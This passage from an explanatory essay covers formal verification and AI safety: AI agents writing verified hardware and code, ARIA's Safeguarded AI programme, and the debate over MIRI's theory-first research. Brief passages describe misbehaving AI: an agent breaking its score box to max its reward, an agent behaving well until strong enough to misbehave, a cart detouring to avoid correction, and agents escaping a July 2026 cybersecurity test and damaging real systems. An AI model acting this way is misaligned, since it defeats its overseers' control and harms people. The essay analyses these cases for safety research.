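A SAT solver looks for a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. To compare two circuits, a tool gives them the same inputs and adds a gate that outputs 1 if their results differ. The circuits are equivalent if the solver establishes that no inputs produce a 1. Hickey lists one such comparison circuit, the "synthesis miter", as a separate link. The Lean kernel couldn't check these links because no public tool could translate general Verilog into Lean, so people have to trust the solver and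 the software that prepares its formulas.

An equivalence check shows only that two versions of a design agree, so it can miss an error carried over from the first to the second. This matters because most of the design didn't start in Lean. The version submitted on 10 August had 902 flip-flops, circuit elements that each store one bit. Of these, 288 (31.9 per cent) came from artefacts that the kernel had checked, and they belong to arithmetic units and the circuits that pass data to and from them. Agents wrote the Verilog for the other 614 directly, including the processor's core. Hickey later submitted a revised design with 1,468 flip-flops but doesn't say what share of them came from checked artefacts.

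Hickey's system has no single theorem that covers everything from its application to its processor design. The verified light switch of Erbsen and colleagues has one, but is a much simpler device. Hickey also had no measurements of a physical device when he wrote, because the chip had not been manufactured. The supplier expected to deliver it in May 2027.

### What Hickey's records show about cost

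Hickey argues that verification, once a burden, now makes fast AI-assisted work possible because one person can direct agents without reading their proofs. His records only partly support this. In the last 4.86 days of the project, he was engaged for at least 37 hours and 21 minutes, or about 7.7 hours a day. The longest stretch in which agents completed work without his input lasted almost 21 hours.

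The study had no comparison project without proofs, so it can't show that verification saved money. The project measured how much verification multiplied the cost, but withdrew the result the same day, after a second run changed the ratio by a factor of 52. One of the three runs gave a ratio between 10 and 100, the range the original claim had ruled out. Hickey also says nobody can calculate a cost per theorem from the records, because the subscriptions didn't charge per request.

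No incorrect proof entered the project's records, as one would expect if the kernel works. But in two weeks the agents and the kernel caught 256 mistakes, including faulty theorem statements, outdated citations, and measurements that people could have thought covered more than they did.

To make theorem statements easier to review, the agents in Hickey's method produce a simpler statement along with each proof, and the kernel checks that it follows from the full theorem. For the cart, the full theorem might depend on dozens of definitions, while the simpler statement could be "a cart moving at 10 m/s, 12 metres from a wall, stops before reaching it." The owner can rely on this statement without reading the definitions, but still has to notice if none of the simpler statements mentions people.

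### Benchmarks of AI-written verified code

Most benchmarks for verified programming give an AI system a formal specification and ask for a program with a proof that the program meets it. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues published a collection of 12,504 specifications. According to ARIA, existing language models solved 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to automatic solvers, whereas in Lean the model has to write more of it.

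*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks. GPT-5.4's results depended heavily on how it was able to work.

| Conditions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Five attempts, with no step-by-step reasoning or search tool | 24.6% |
| Reasoning, a search tool for Lean's library, and up to 10 calls to the model | 60.3% |
| The same, with up to 50 calls | 95.0% |

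GPT-5, an earlier model, solved 22.5 per cent of these tasks under roughly the first set of conditions, so most of the improvement came from giving the model time, tools and a record of its earlier attempts. The runs with 10 calls cost about 15 cents per task at list prices, under optimistic assumptions about discounts for repeated text. Yao considers the benchmark effectively saturated, although a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, solved only 57 per cent of the tasks with 50 calls.

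These tasks are small, and each comes with a specification. Yao left out large parts of the original collection because their specifications came from automatic translations of informal descriptions or from code found online. So good specifications were hard to obtain even for a benchmark.

*Vero* (2026) sets a harder test, in which agents must write and verify whole projects with several modules, and reports that current agents still fall short. Agents can also try to prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the reference program is wrong. Such proofs exposed errors in the benchmark, which were then corrected, but they can't show that a consistent specification leaves something out.

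*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This guarantee is valuable, but it doesn't show that the compressed files are any smaller, since a program that merely copied every file would also satisfy it.

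### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started with a much broader goal than verified software. Its first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the framework for guaranteed safe AI. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI agents. It wanted quantitative guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

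The programme had three parts: tools for writing models, specifications and proofs; machine learning; and practical applications. Nine teams received places in the applications part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The intended uses included energy networks and clinical trials. One team, working on medicine supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

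ARIA had reserved £18 million for one organisation to develop the machine-learning part, but cancelled the award in November 2025. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that ARIA would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. ARIA moved the money to the tools, which it now wanted to cover software, hardware and multi-agent systems as well as physical control.

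ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications. According to the programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*, these projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI to users than a general chat service. The plan relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had disproved this. Nora Ammann became director and Dalrymple an adviser.

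In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's call for proposals that month offered £20 million. In each eight-week cycle, teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA has since announced £22 million for eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones.

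ARIA gives two main reasons for choosing cybersecurity. The first is that AI has made attacks easier, and one model found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The second is that software is well suited to proof, because an attacker on a network can only send bits, and engineers can in principle describe everything a program might do with them. An earlier American programme, HACMS, used proof to protect a helicopter's control software, and expert attackers then failed to break that software.

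The call excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with supply chains or use physical leaks. ARIA estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of that cost in place.

ARIA never built a gatekeeper, so the change of direction isn't evidence that one can't work. ARIA still funds theoretical research on broader questions, including Kosoy's learning-theoretic work, and hopes to return to physical systems later. But the programme's first large demonstrations will now be in an area where engineers can write unusually accurate environment models, so the results will provide little evidence about whether anyone can model a hospital or a city street well enough.

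### How far cheaper proofs reduce the total cost

Proofs now take little effort for many small programs with clear specifications, and xv6 shows that agents can also manage a very large proof under expert direction. The total saving depends on how much of the verification work was proof. Suppose the cart's makers would need 1,000 hours to verify its controller by hand: 700 for the proofs, 150 for the specification, and 150 for measuring the brakes and sensors. If agents cut the proof time by a factor of 30, the total falls to about 323 hours, and it would still be 300 if the proofs took no time.

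AI-written proofs save more work when a program changes often. Engineers used to have to repair the proof by hand after each change, which discouraged them from verifying anything still under development. If the specification stays the same, AI agents can now redo the proof and the proof assistant's kernel can check it, without anyone reviewing the specification again.

AI can also help with specifications, but the savings are harder to measure. *SpecAgent* (2026) presents a system that writes formal specifications for programs for about $0.62. It contrasts this with a five-month manual project to specify and verify software that reads security certificates. The comparison is loose because the $0.62 runs didn't attempt the same project. A specification that an agent derives from existing code may also describe a bug as the intended behaviour. Hickey's method avoids this by using an interview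 and a search for contradictions to record what the human wants before the agents write any code.

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes that people review only the specifications of a program's public modules, along with measurements of properties such as speed. Nobody has yet tested its estimate that this would reduce human review by more than 90 per cent. The SSH error suggests that this approach is risky, because each line matters more when reviewers read far fewer of them, and two swapped symbols in a specification are easy to miss.

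Most developers still rely on code review and tests because these are cheaper, according to *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026). The paper proposes a tool that would let them ask formal questions about programs written in ordinary languages and receive a proof about a formal model of the program. This could make proofs far more common, but it would add a new model gap, between the program and the model that the tool creates, so the tool would not necessarily guarantee that its answers are right about the program itself.

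Environment models have benefited least from AI-written proof. An agent can write the equations for a braking cart in seconds, but engineers still have to test the brakes on the actual floor. Automating proofs doesn't shorten the trials needed to show that failures are rare, and a proof can't determine how much risk the warehouse's workers should accept in exchange for faster deliveries.

These remaining costs may be affordable for a cart with a small verified monitor. The cart's makers could use AI agents to extend the monitor's proof down to the machine code and spend most of their budget on testing the brakes and sensors. Cheap proofs would help much less with an agent that runs a business, because nobody yet has a specification or an environment model to base them on.

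## Should the theory be finished before anyone builds?

AI agents can now write many proofs with little human effort, but someone still has to define what the proofs should establish, and nobody has done that for an agent with open-ended tasks. Researchers at MIRI argued for years that these definitions belong to a theory of how agents reason and choose, and that people need this theory before they can safely build very capable agents. Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022) counts this research among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

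### The argument for theory first

Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, set out the argument in a 2015 essay, *MIRI's Approach*. He starts from the premise that testing can't be enough for a system more capable than people. A powerful search finds solutions that its designers did not foresee, as Bird and Layzell's evolved radio showed, so designers also need to understand why the search will produce only acceptable ones. This premise is most convincing for failures that nobody can undo, since people can measure a fault rate with a thousand test carts only because they survive the faults and can count them.

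Soares then argues that nobody could build a safe agent even with unlimited computing power. He imagines a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to factories and laboratories, whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. If a box gave the computer a score for its actions, people would know in principle how to write the program, a limited version of AIXI. But the program would work only if the box were indestructible, because otherwise the best plan would probably be to break the box open and set the score to the maximum.

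Diamond is harder, because the computer must look inside its predictions and count carbon atoms bonded to four others. AIXI's hypotheses predict sensor readings without labelling anything as carbon. Even if the programmers found the right label, it would have to keep its meaning when the computer replaced its theory of atoms with one about protons, neutrons and electrons. The cart's engineers avoid this problem by drawing the map and marking the walls themselves. If the cart learned its own model from camera images, the model might contain nothing labelled "wall" for the specification to refer to.

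The remaining premise is that a problem nobody can solve in principle isn't ready for practical work. Soares cites an 1836 essay in which Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine must be a hoax. Poe reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while chess moves do not. The machine was a hoax, but Poe was wrong to think that no machine could play chess, and someone with his understanding could not have started on a practical chess program. Soares thinks that people who can't say how they would write a program even for an arbitrarily large computer probably lack concepts as well as computing power.

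MIRI therefore looked for problems that would remain even if the task were far simpler. It favoured problems that other researchers were neglecting and that people could not safely leave to a machine, since it is hard to trust a machine to design reliable reasoning when its own reasoning is unreliable. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the aim as building agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined.

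Soares had already classed conversation as a problem that people could solve in principle, so the success of language models doesn't refute the argument. But these models also use the word "diamond" correctly, although nobody wrote a theory of how to represent it. Training can evidently produce useful concepts before anyone understands them. Nobody yet knows whether an agent that searched hard for plans its network rated as "more diamond" would make diamond or something the network misclassified as diamond.

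### Cannonballs and concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, defended this research in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue MIRI published in 2018. It is set in a world that has aeroplanes but not calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso thinks a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing the nose at it and steering. Beth's institute is trying to work out how fast an ideal cannon must fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth replies that anyone who could plan the trip would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

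In the real world, Newton's laws give the answer. The ball keeps circling if gravity provides exactly the acceleration needed to follow the Earth's curve:

v²/R = g, so v = √(gR) ≈ √(9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second.

No cannon can do this, but the same balance explains why a space station 400 kilometres up travels at about 7,700 metres per second. In the dialogue, the cannonball stands for research on tiling, or whether an agent would keep its own safeguards. Another of Beth's projects, adding up many tiny vectors, stands for work on logical uncertainty, such as logical induction.

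The dialogue claims less for theory than its critics often assume. Beth says no theorem would make her certain where a rocket will land. She is trying to raise the chance of success from near zero, not from 99 to 100 per cent. Soares writes that the point of a formal understanding "is not to run the resulting algorithms". Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, never calculated every possible game, for example. In 2017 Soares added that he didn't expect an AGI's code to need a safety proof to be worth running.

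The uncomputability of AIXI is therefore not an objection to this research. But even if the research succeeded completely, it would only give engineers better terms for writing a specification and an environment model, and they would still have to prove that a particular machine meets the specification. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* makes the similar point that Newtonian mechanics was useful for getting to the Moon but not sufficient, and that many of the other problems were at least as difficult.

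### Would the theory apply to real systems?

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. He imagined that the institute had built an AGI with a formal argument for its safety, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent if the institute switched the AGI on. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that the AGI's model of the world might have a flaw that appeared only after the AGI had changed its surroundings.

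Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work on cryptography, who feared that a safety proof would be wrong or would rest on a wrong definition of safety. Dai noted that both errors still happen in cryptography after decades of research. Karnofsky's objection is strong against a plan to release an all-powerful agent on the basis of a proof alone, but weaker against the claim that designers should understand what they build. Yudkowsky accepts in his dialogue that no theorem can guarantee a physical result.

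Another difficulty was the time lag between theory and use. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said he would like to see research on "tripwires", hidden runtime monitors that would shut an AGI down if it departed from expected behaviour. Tallinn admitted that nobody could assess their exact value, because nobody knew how far off the time was when they might be needed. Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue.

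In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led the funder Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, estimated that a mature version of MIRI's theory had about a 10 per cent chance of helping significantly, or about 20 per cent if researchers did little other safety work. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, but he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design or repair one. Open Philanthropy had asked seven professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers. Their reviews suggested that this research would reduce the risk from advanced AI less than other technical work, though some reviewers found Fallenstein and Kumar's proofs about reflection novel and impressive.

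Dewey nonetheless wanted the research to continue, partly because few others would fund it or do it. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a discussion of his assessment, quotes a similar argument from 2017, that MIRI's research is useful because it rests on a combination of assumptions no other group is exploring. A 10 per cent chance that the research helps significantly can justify funding a small team, but it is a weak reason to ask everyone else to wait before building.

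Critics also asked which failure the theory would prevent. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an earlier essay that uses the rocket analogy, compares this to asking what would go wrong on a rocket if nobody had developed calculus. MIRI's researchers expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many kinds of failure, rather than to prevent one specific accident.

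In his reply to Dewey, Soares compared early design mistakes to a 1970s choice in the programming language C. C marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this still causes security flaws. The example shows that an early choice can do lasting harm, but it is poor evidence for finishing the theory first, because programmers already knew they could store the length.

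Readers of a copy of the MIRI essay asked Soares whether AI is the kind of subject that has such a theory. One compared it to computer graphics, where programmers combine many approximations and judge them by experiment. Soares replied with the example of 1970s expert systems, which relied on large collections of improvised rules. Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which replaced many of these rules with a single method for reasoning under uncertainty. The reader answered that the models had replaced such rules in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing expert systems almost everywhere.

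Another reader suggested that assuming unlimited computing power creates problems. AIXI has enough computing power to use one complete model of the world, so it seems puzzling how its concept of carbon could carry over to a new theory of physics. An agent with limited resources has to use several models at different levels of detail, so it needs ways to connect them from the start. If this is right, some of the difficulty in the diamond problem comes from the way Soares simplified it.

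### The case for existing methods

In *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that people might build AGI with methods much like those they already had, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, safety researchers could learn from experiments on existing systems. If they found that such systems couldn't be made safe, a clear demonstration of this would help persuade people not to build them.

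Christiano also thought that an AI system could be safe without understanding human wishes precisely. Even a vague understanding of people would include the fact that they don't want the system to kill them. A system that was roughly right about what people want would ask before acting and avoid manipulating anyone, so people could correct its remaining errors. Dewey found this persuasive. He also expected that if designers lacked some important piece of theory, at least a few informative failures would occur before AI systems became extremely powerful. He accepted that other failures might not appear until later, such as an agent that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave.

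The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether correction keeps working as agents become more capable. Small errors can shrink over time if a slightly mistaken agent still lets people change it, but not if the mistake gives it a reason to resist. The embedded cart that takes the longer route to avoid a technician shows how ordinary planning can create such a reason, and existing corrigibility theorems are too restrictive to rule this out.

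Christiano still supported mathematical work and later founded ARC, which plans to develop a theory of failure rates for networks that people actually train. This focus gives the theory a better chance of applying to real systems.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether a precise theory of rationality is possible. In *Realism about rationality* (2018), he contrasted momentum, which a short equation defines exactly, with evolutionary fitness, a useful concept that depends on many details of an organism and its surroundings. If rationality is more like fitness, even a perfect theory of ideal agents may support few exact conclusions about real ones.

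Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2021, in an exchange reproduced in a discussion between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky held that any AI system able to make plans with a very large effect on the world must reason about consequences in a way that makes it dangerous by default. Ngo asked for evidence, such as a surprising prediction made in advance, that this idea of "consequentialism" was defined well enough to predict anything. Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong test, because consequentialism is a tool for reasoning, like calculus or probability theory, and nobody expects calculus alone to predict a planet, as they would a claim about the world such as Newton's theory of gravity. Ngo answered that calculus applies to mechanics so clearly that there is hardly any room for confusion, which he didn't think was true of consequentialism.

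Ngo's demand is reasonable for verification. Engineers can prove that the cart's braking margin never becomes negative because the margin is a formula, but they can't prove anything about how "consequentialist" its planner is until someone defines the term. Some of MIRI's own concepts, such as logical inductors and reflection principles, have exact definitions, but there is no evidence that any trained system satisfies them.

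### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI itself moved away from the plan. In November 2018, it announced that it was also looking for new foundations for AI systems that people could understand from the start, and that it would keep most of its new results private. In December 2020, it reported that this work had largely failed. In 2021, a staff member said that Yudkowsky and Soares regarded their past alignment research as a failure too, and knew of no new direction promising enough to become MIRI's focus.

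In January 2024, MIRI ranked its priorities as policy, then public communication, then research. It considered research very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree on an international suspension of work on the most advanced AI. Its team working on the theory of agents left later that year.

These decisions are evidence against the hope that a small group could complete the theory before others built very capable systems. They don't refute the original premises. MIRI still believed that building such systems without understanding them was dangerous, but it had concluded that the understanding would come too late. The group produced lasting results, such as logical induction, but not a design for a safe agent.

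### Testing the historical analogies

Soares supports his argument with Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on chess, which he describes as explaining how to program a computer to play perfectly. Shannon pointed out that a machine could in principle examine every line of play to the end, but he estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ of them. At one per microsecond, a computer would need more than 10¹⁰⁶ years to choose its first move.

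Most of the paper is about practical methods. Shannon proposed scoring a position by its pieces, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, plus small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The computer would look a few moves ahead and choose the move that led to the best score against good replies. Looking three moves ahead for each side would produce about a billion positions, which a machine could score in about 17 minutes at one per microsecond. To save time, Shannon also suggested following mainly forceful moves, such as captures and checks.

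Programmers had a computer playing complete games of chess before the end of the 1950s. During the 46 years that Soares counts between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, they built and tested programs, improving both their search methods and their scoring rules. Shannon's paper is therefore evidence that a clear theory is valuable, but not that theory should be finished before practical work starts. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already analysed perfect play in 1913, but Shannon's approximations gave programmers something they could run.

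Steam engines came long before the theory that explained them. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824. In modern terms, Carnot's limit on the share of heat an engine can turn into work is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 100 °C and releases it at 20 °C can convert at most 1 − 293/373, or about 21 per cent. Engineers learned from the formula that they needed higher temperatures, but it did not stop boilers from exploding. An explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,100 people in 1865, and safety improved mainly through inspections and construction standards written after such accidents.

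The Wright brothers relied on measurement more than theory. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. The standard formula for lift included a multiplying constant, which engineers generally took to be 0.005. The brothers' results pointed to about 0.0033, so the old value overstated lift by about half. They built a small wind tunnel and tested some 200 wing shapes. They flew a powered aeroplane in 1903, 15 years before Ludwig Prandtl published a theory that could calculate the lift of a real wing. Otto Lilienthal, whose measurements they had studied, died in a glider crash in 1896. The Wrights practised low over sand, where they could usually walk away from a crash.

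Modern cryptography comes closest to the theory-first approach. Designers define what an attacker can do and what counts as a break, then prove that breaking the system would require solving a problem believed to be hard. Both of the failures Dai feared have happened since. OCB2, a method of encrypting and authenticating messages, had a security proof published in 2004, but in 2018 researchers found an error in it and showed how to forge messages. In 2017, other researchers broke the main security protocol for Wi-Fi by tricking devices into reinstalling a key they had already used. Earlier proofs about the protocol were still valid, but they didn't cover this step. Users could install corrected software, but it couldn't protect data that an attacker had already read.

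| Field | How theory and practice developed | Cost of a failure | Could people try again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Principle and practical methods in the same paper | A lost game | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Steam engines | Practice led by more than a century | Up to hundreds of deaths, occasionally more | Yes, after local disasters |
| Early flight | Measurement led, with theory following | Usually the pilot's life at most | Yes, and careful pilots kept most failures cheap |
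| Cryptography | Definitions and proofs often came first | Stolen money or secrets | Yes for the design, but not for secrets already lost |

Soares has a better example in Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out in 1936 which problems a computer could solve, before anyone had built an electronic one. But a list of successes can't show how often early theory helps, because it leaves out theories that led nowhere. More importantly, people survived the failures in all these fields and used them to improve the next design. History gives good reason to build early when that is possible, but it can't show whether it would be possible with a very capable agent, and Soares's premise about testing depends on whether it would.

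### Developing the design and the proof together

The developers of seL4 worked on the theory and the software together, instead of finishing either one first. They started with a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. The prototype could run ordinary programs on a simulated processor, so the designers could test whether the kernel was usable. A tool also translated the prototype into the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant, where another team tried to prove that it matched the abstract specification. Programmers then rewrote the prototype by hand in C for speed, and the proof team proved that the C code does only what the translated prototype allows.

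Work on the first proof led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the translated prototype. About half of these corrected faults in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code before verification began, and the proof revealed another 144. The designers also accepted restrictions, such as having the kernel respond to interrupts only at chosen points while it is working, because allowing for an interrupt at any instruction would have made the proof far harder.

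The cart's engineers could work in the same way, using the proof to decide what to build and the prototype to find false assumptions. Suppose the braking proof requires the monitor to run every tenth of a second, but in the prototype the route planner sometimes delays it. The engineers could move the monitor to its own processor and then prove a timing limit for that processor.

This method worked for seL4 partly because developers knew from decades of earlier kernels what a kernel should do, and because a crash in a simulator harms nobody. It suits a monitor, an isolated environment or a tool with a narrow task for the same reasons. An agent that runs a business has no comparable specification, and its mistakes affect other people. Joint development can still help to discover missing theory, but early failures still need to do little harm. Fallenstein and Kumar, for example, found that HOL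 caused difficulties that their work on paper had not revealed.

### Less time for each approach

Because AI is advancing fast, the argument for finishing the theory first has become an argument for stopping development. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban on building superhuman AI. A public statement that year, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among many others, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Such a ban would give researchers time to work on the theory, but governments would have to enforce it everywhere. It would also require more of them than an agreement to use gatekeepers, and Ammann wrote in May 2026 that even a timely international agreement of that kind had become less likely.

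Progress strengthens the case for existing methods in one respect, because the most capable systems are still trained neural networks that researchers can study. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus on safeguards that developers can quickly add to current training methods, because AGI might arrive soon. They assume that capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps relative to the resources invested, so that tests on each generation reveal problems before the next one arrives. But even steady growth can be too fast for researchers to keep up. If they need a year to understand a failure and a new generation appears every four months, three more generations will arrive before they understand it.

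The escape of agents from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 provided evidence for both sides. People discovered a serious failure and survived it, as Dewey had expected. But the agents damaged real systems outside the test, so developers can't assume that testing a capable agent is harmless.

AI-written proofs help joint development most, because proofs can now be updated as quickly as the design changes. ARIA's eight-week cycles depend on this. Progress in AI also has little effect on the cart's braking proof, which would still hold for a far more capable planner as long as that planner could not bypass the monitor.

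AI systems might also develop the missing theory themselves. Karnofsky suggested in 2012 that an AI tool that only answered questions, like a route planner displaying a map, could help so much that it would make earlier work on the theory irrelevant. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Shah thought it reasonably likely that people could use such limited systems safely for long enough to matter, because a harmful plan would have to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out didn't notice the danger. Yudkowsky answered that any system able to do such research well enough would already be dangerous because the work itself is so powerful.

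Proof assistants resolve part of this disagreement, because people can use them to check a proof from a system they don't trust. But a proof assistant can't check whether a definition of safety is the right one. An AI system could give the warehouse's owner a hundred definitions of a harmless cart, each with a valid proof that the cart satisfies it, and the owner would still have to find out which of them describes a cart that people can safely work beside.
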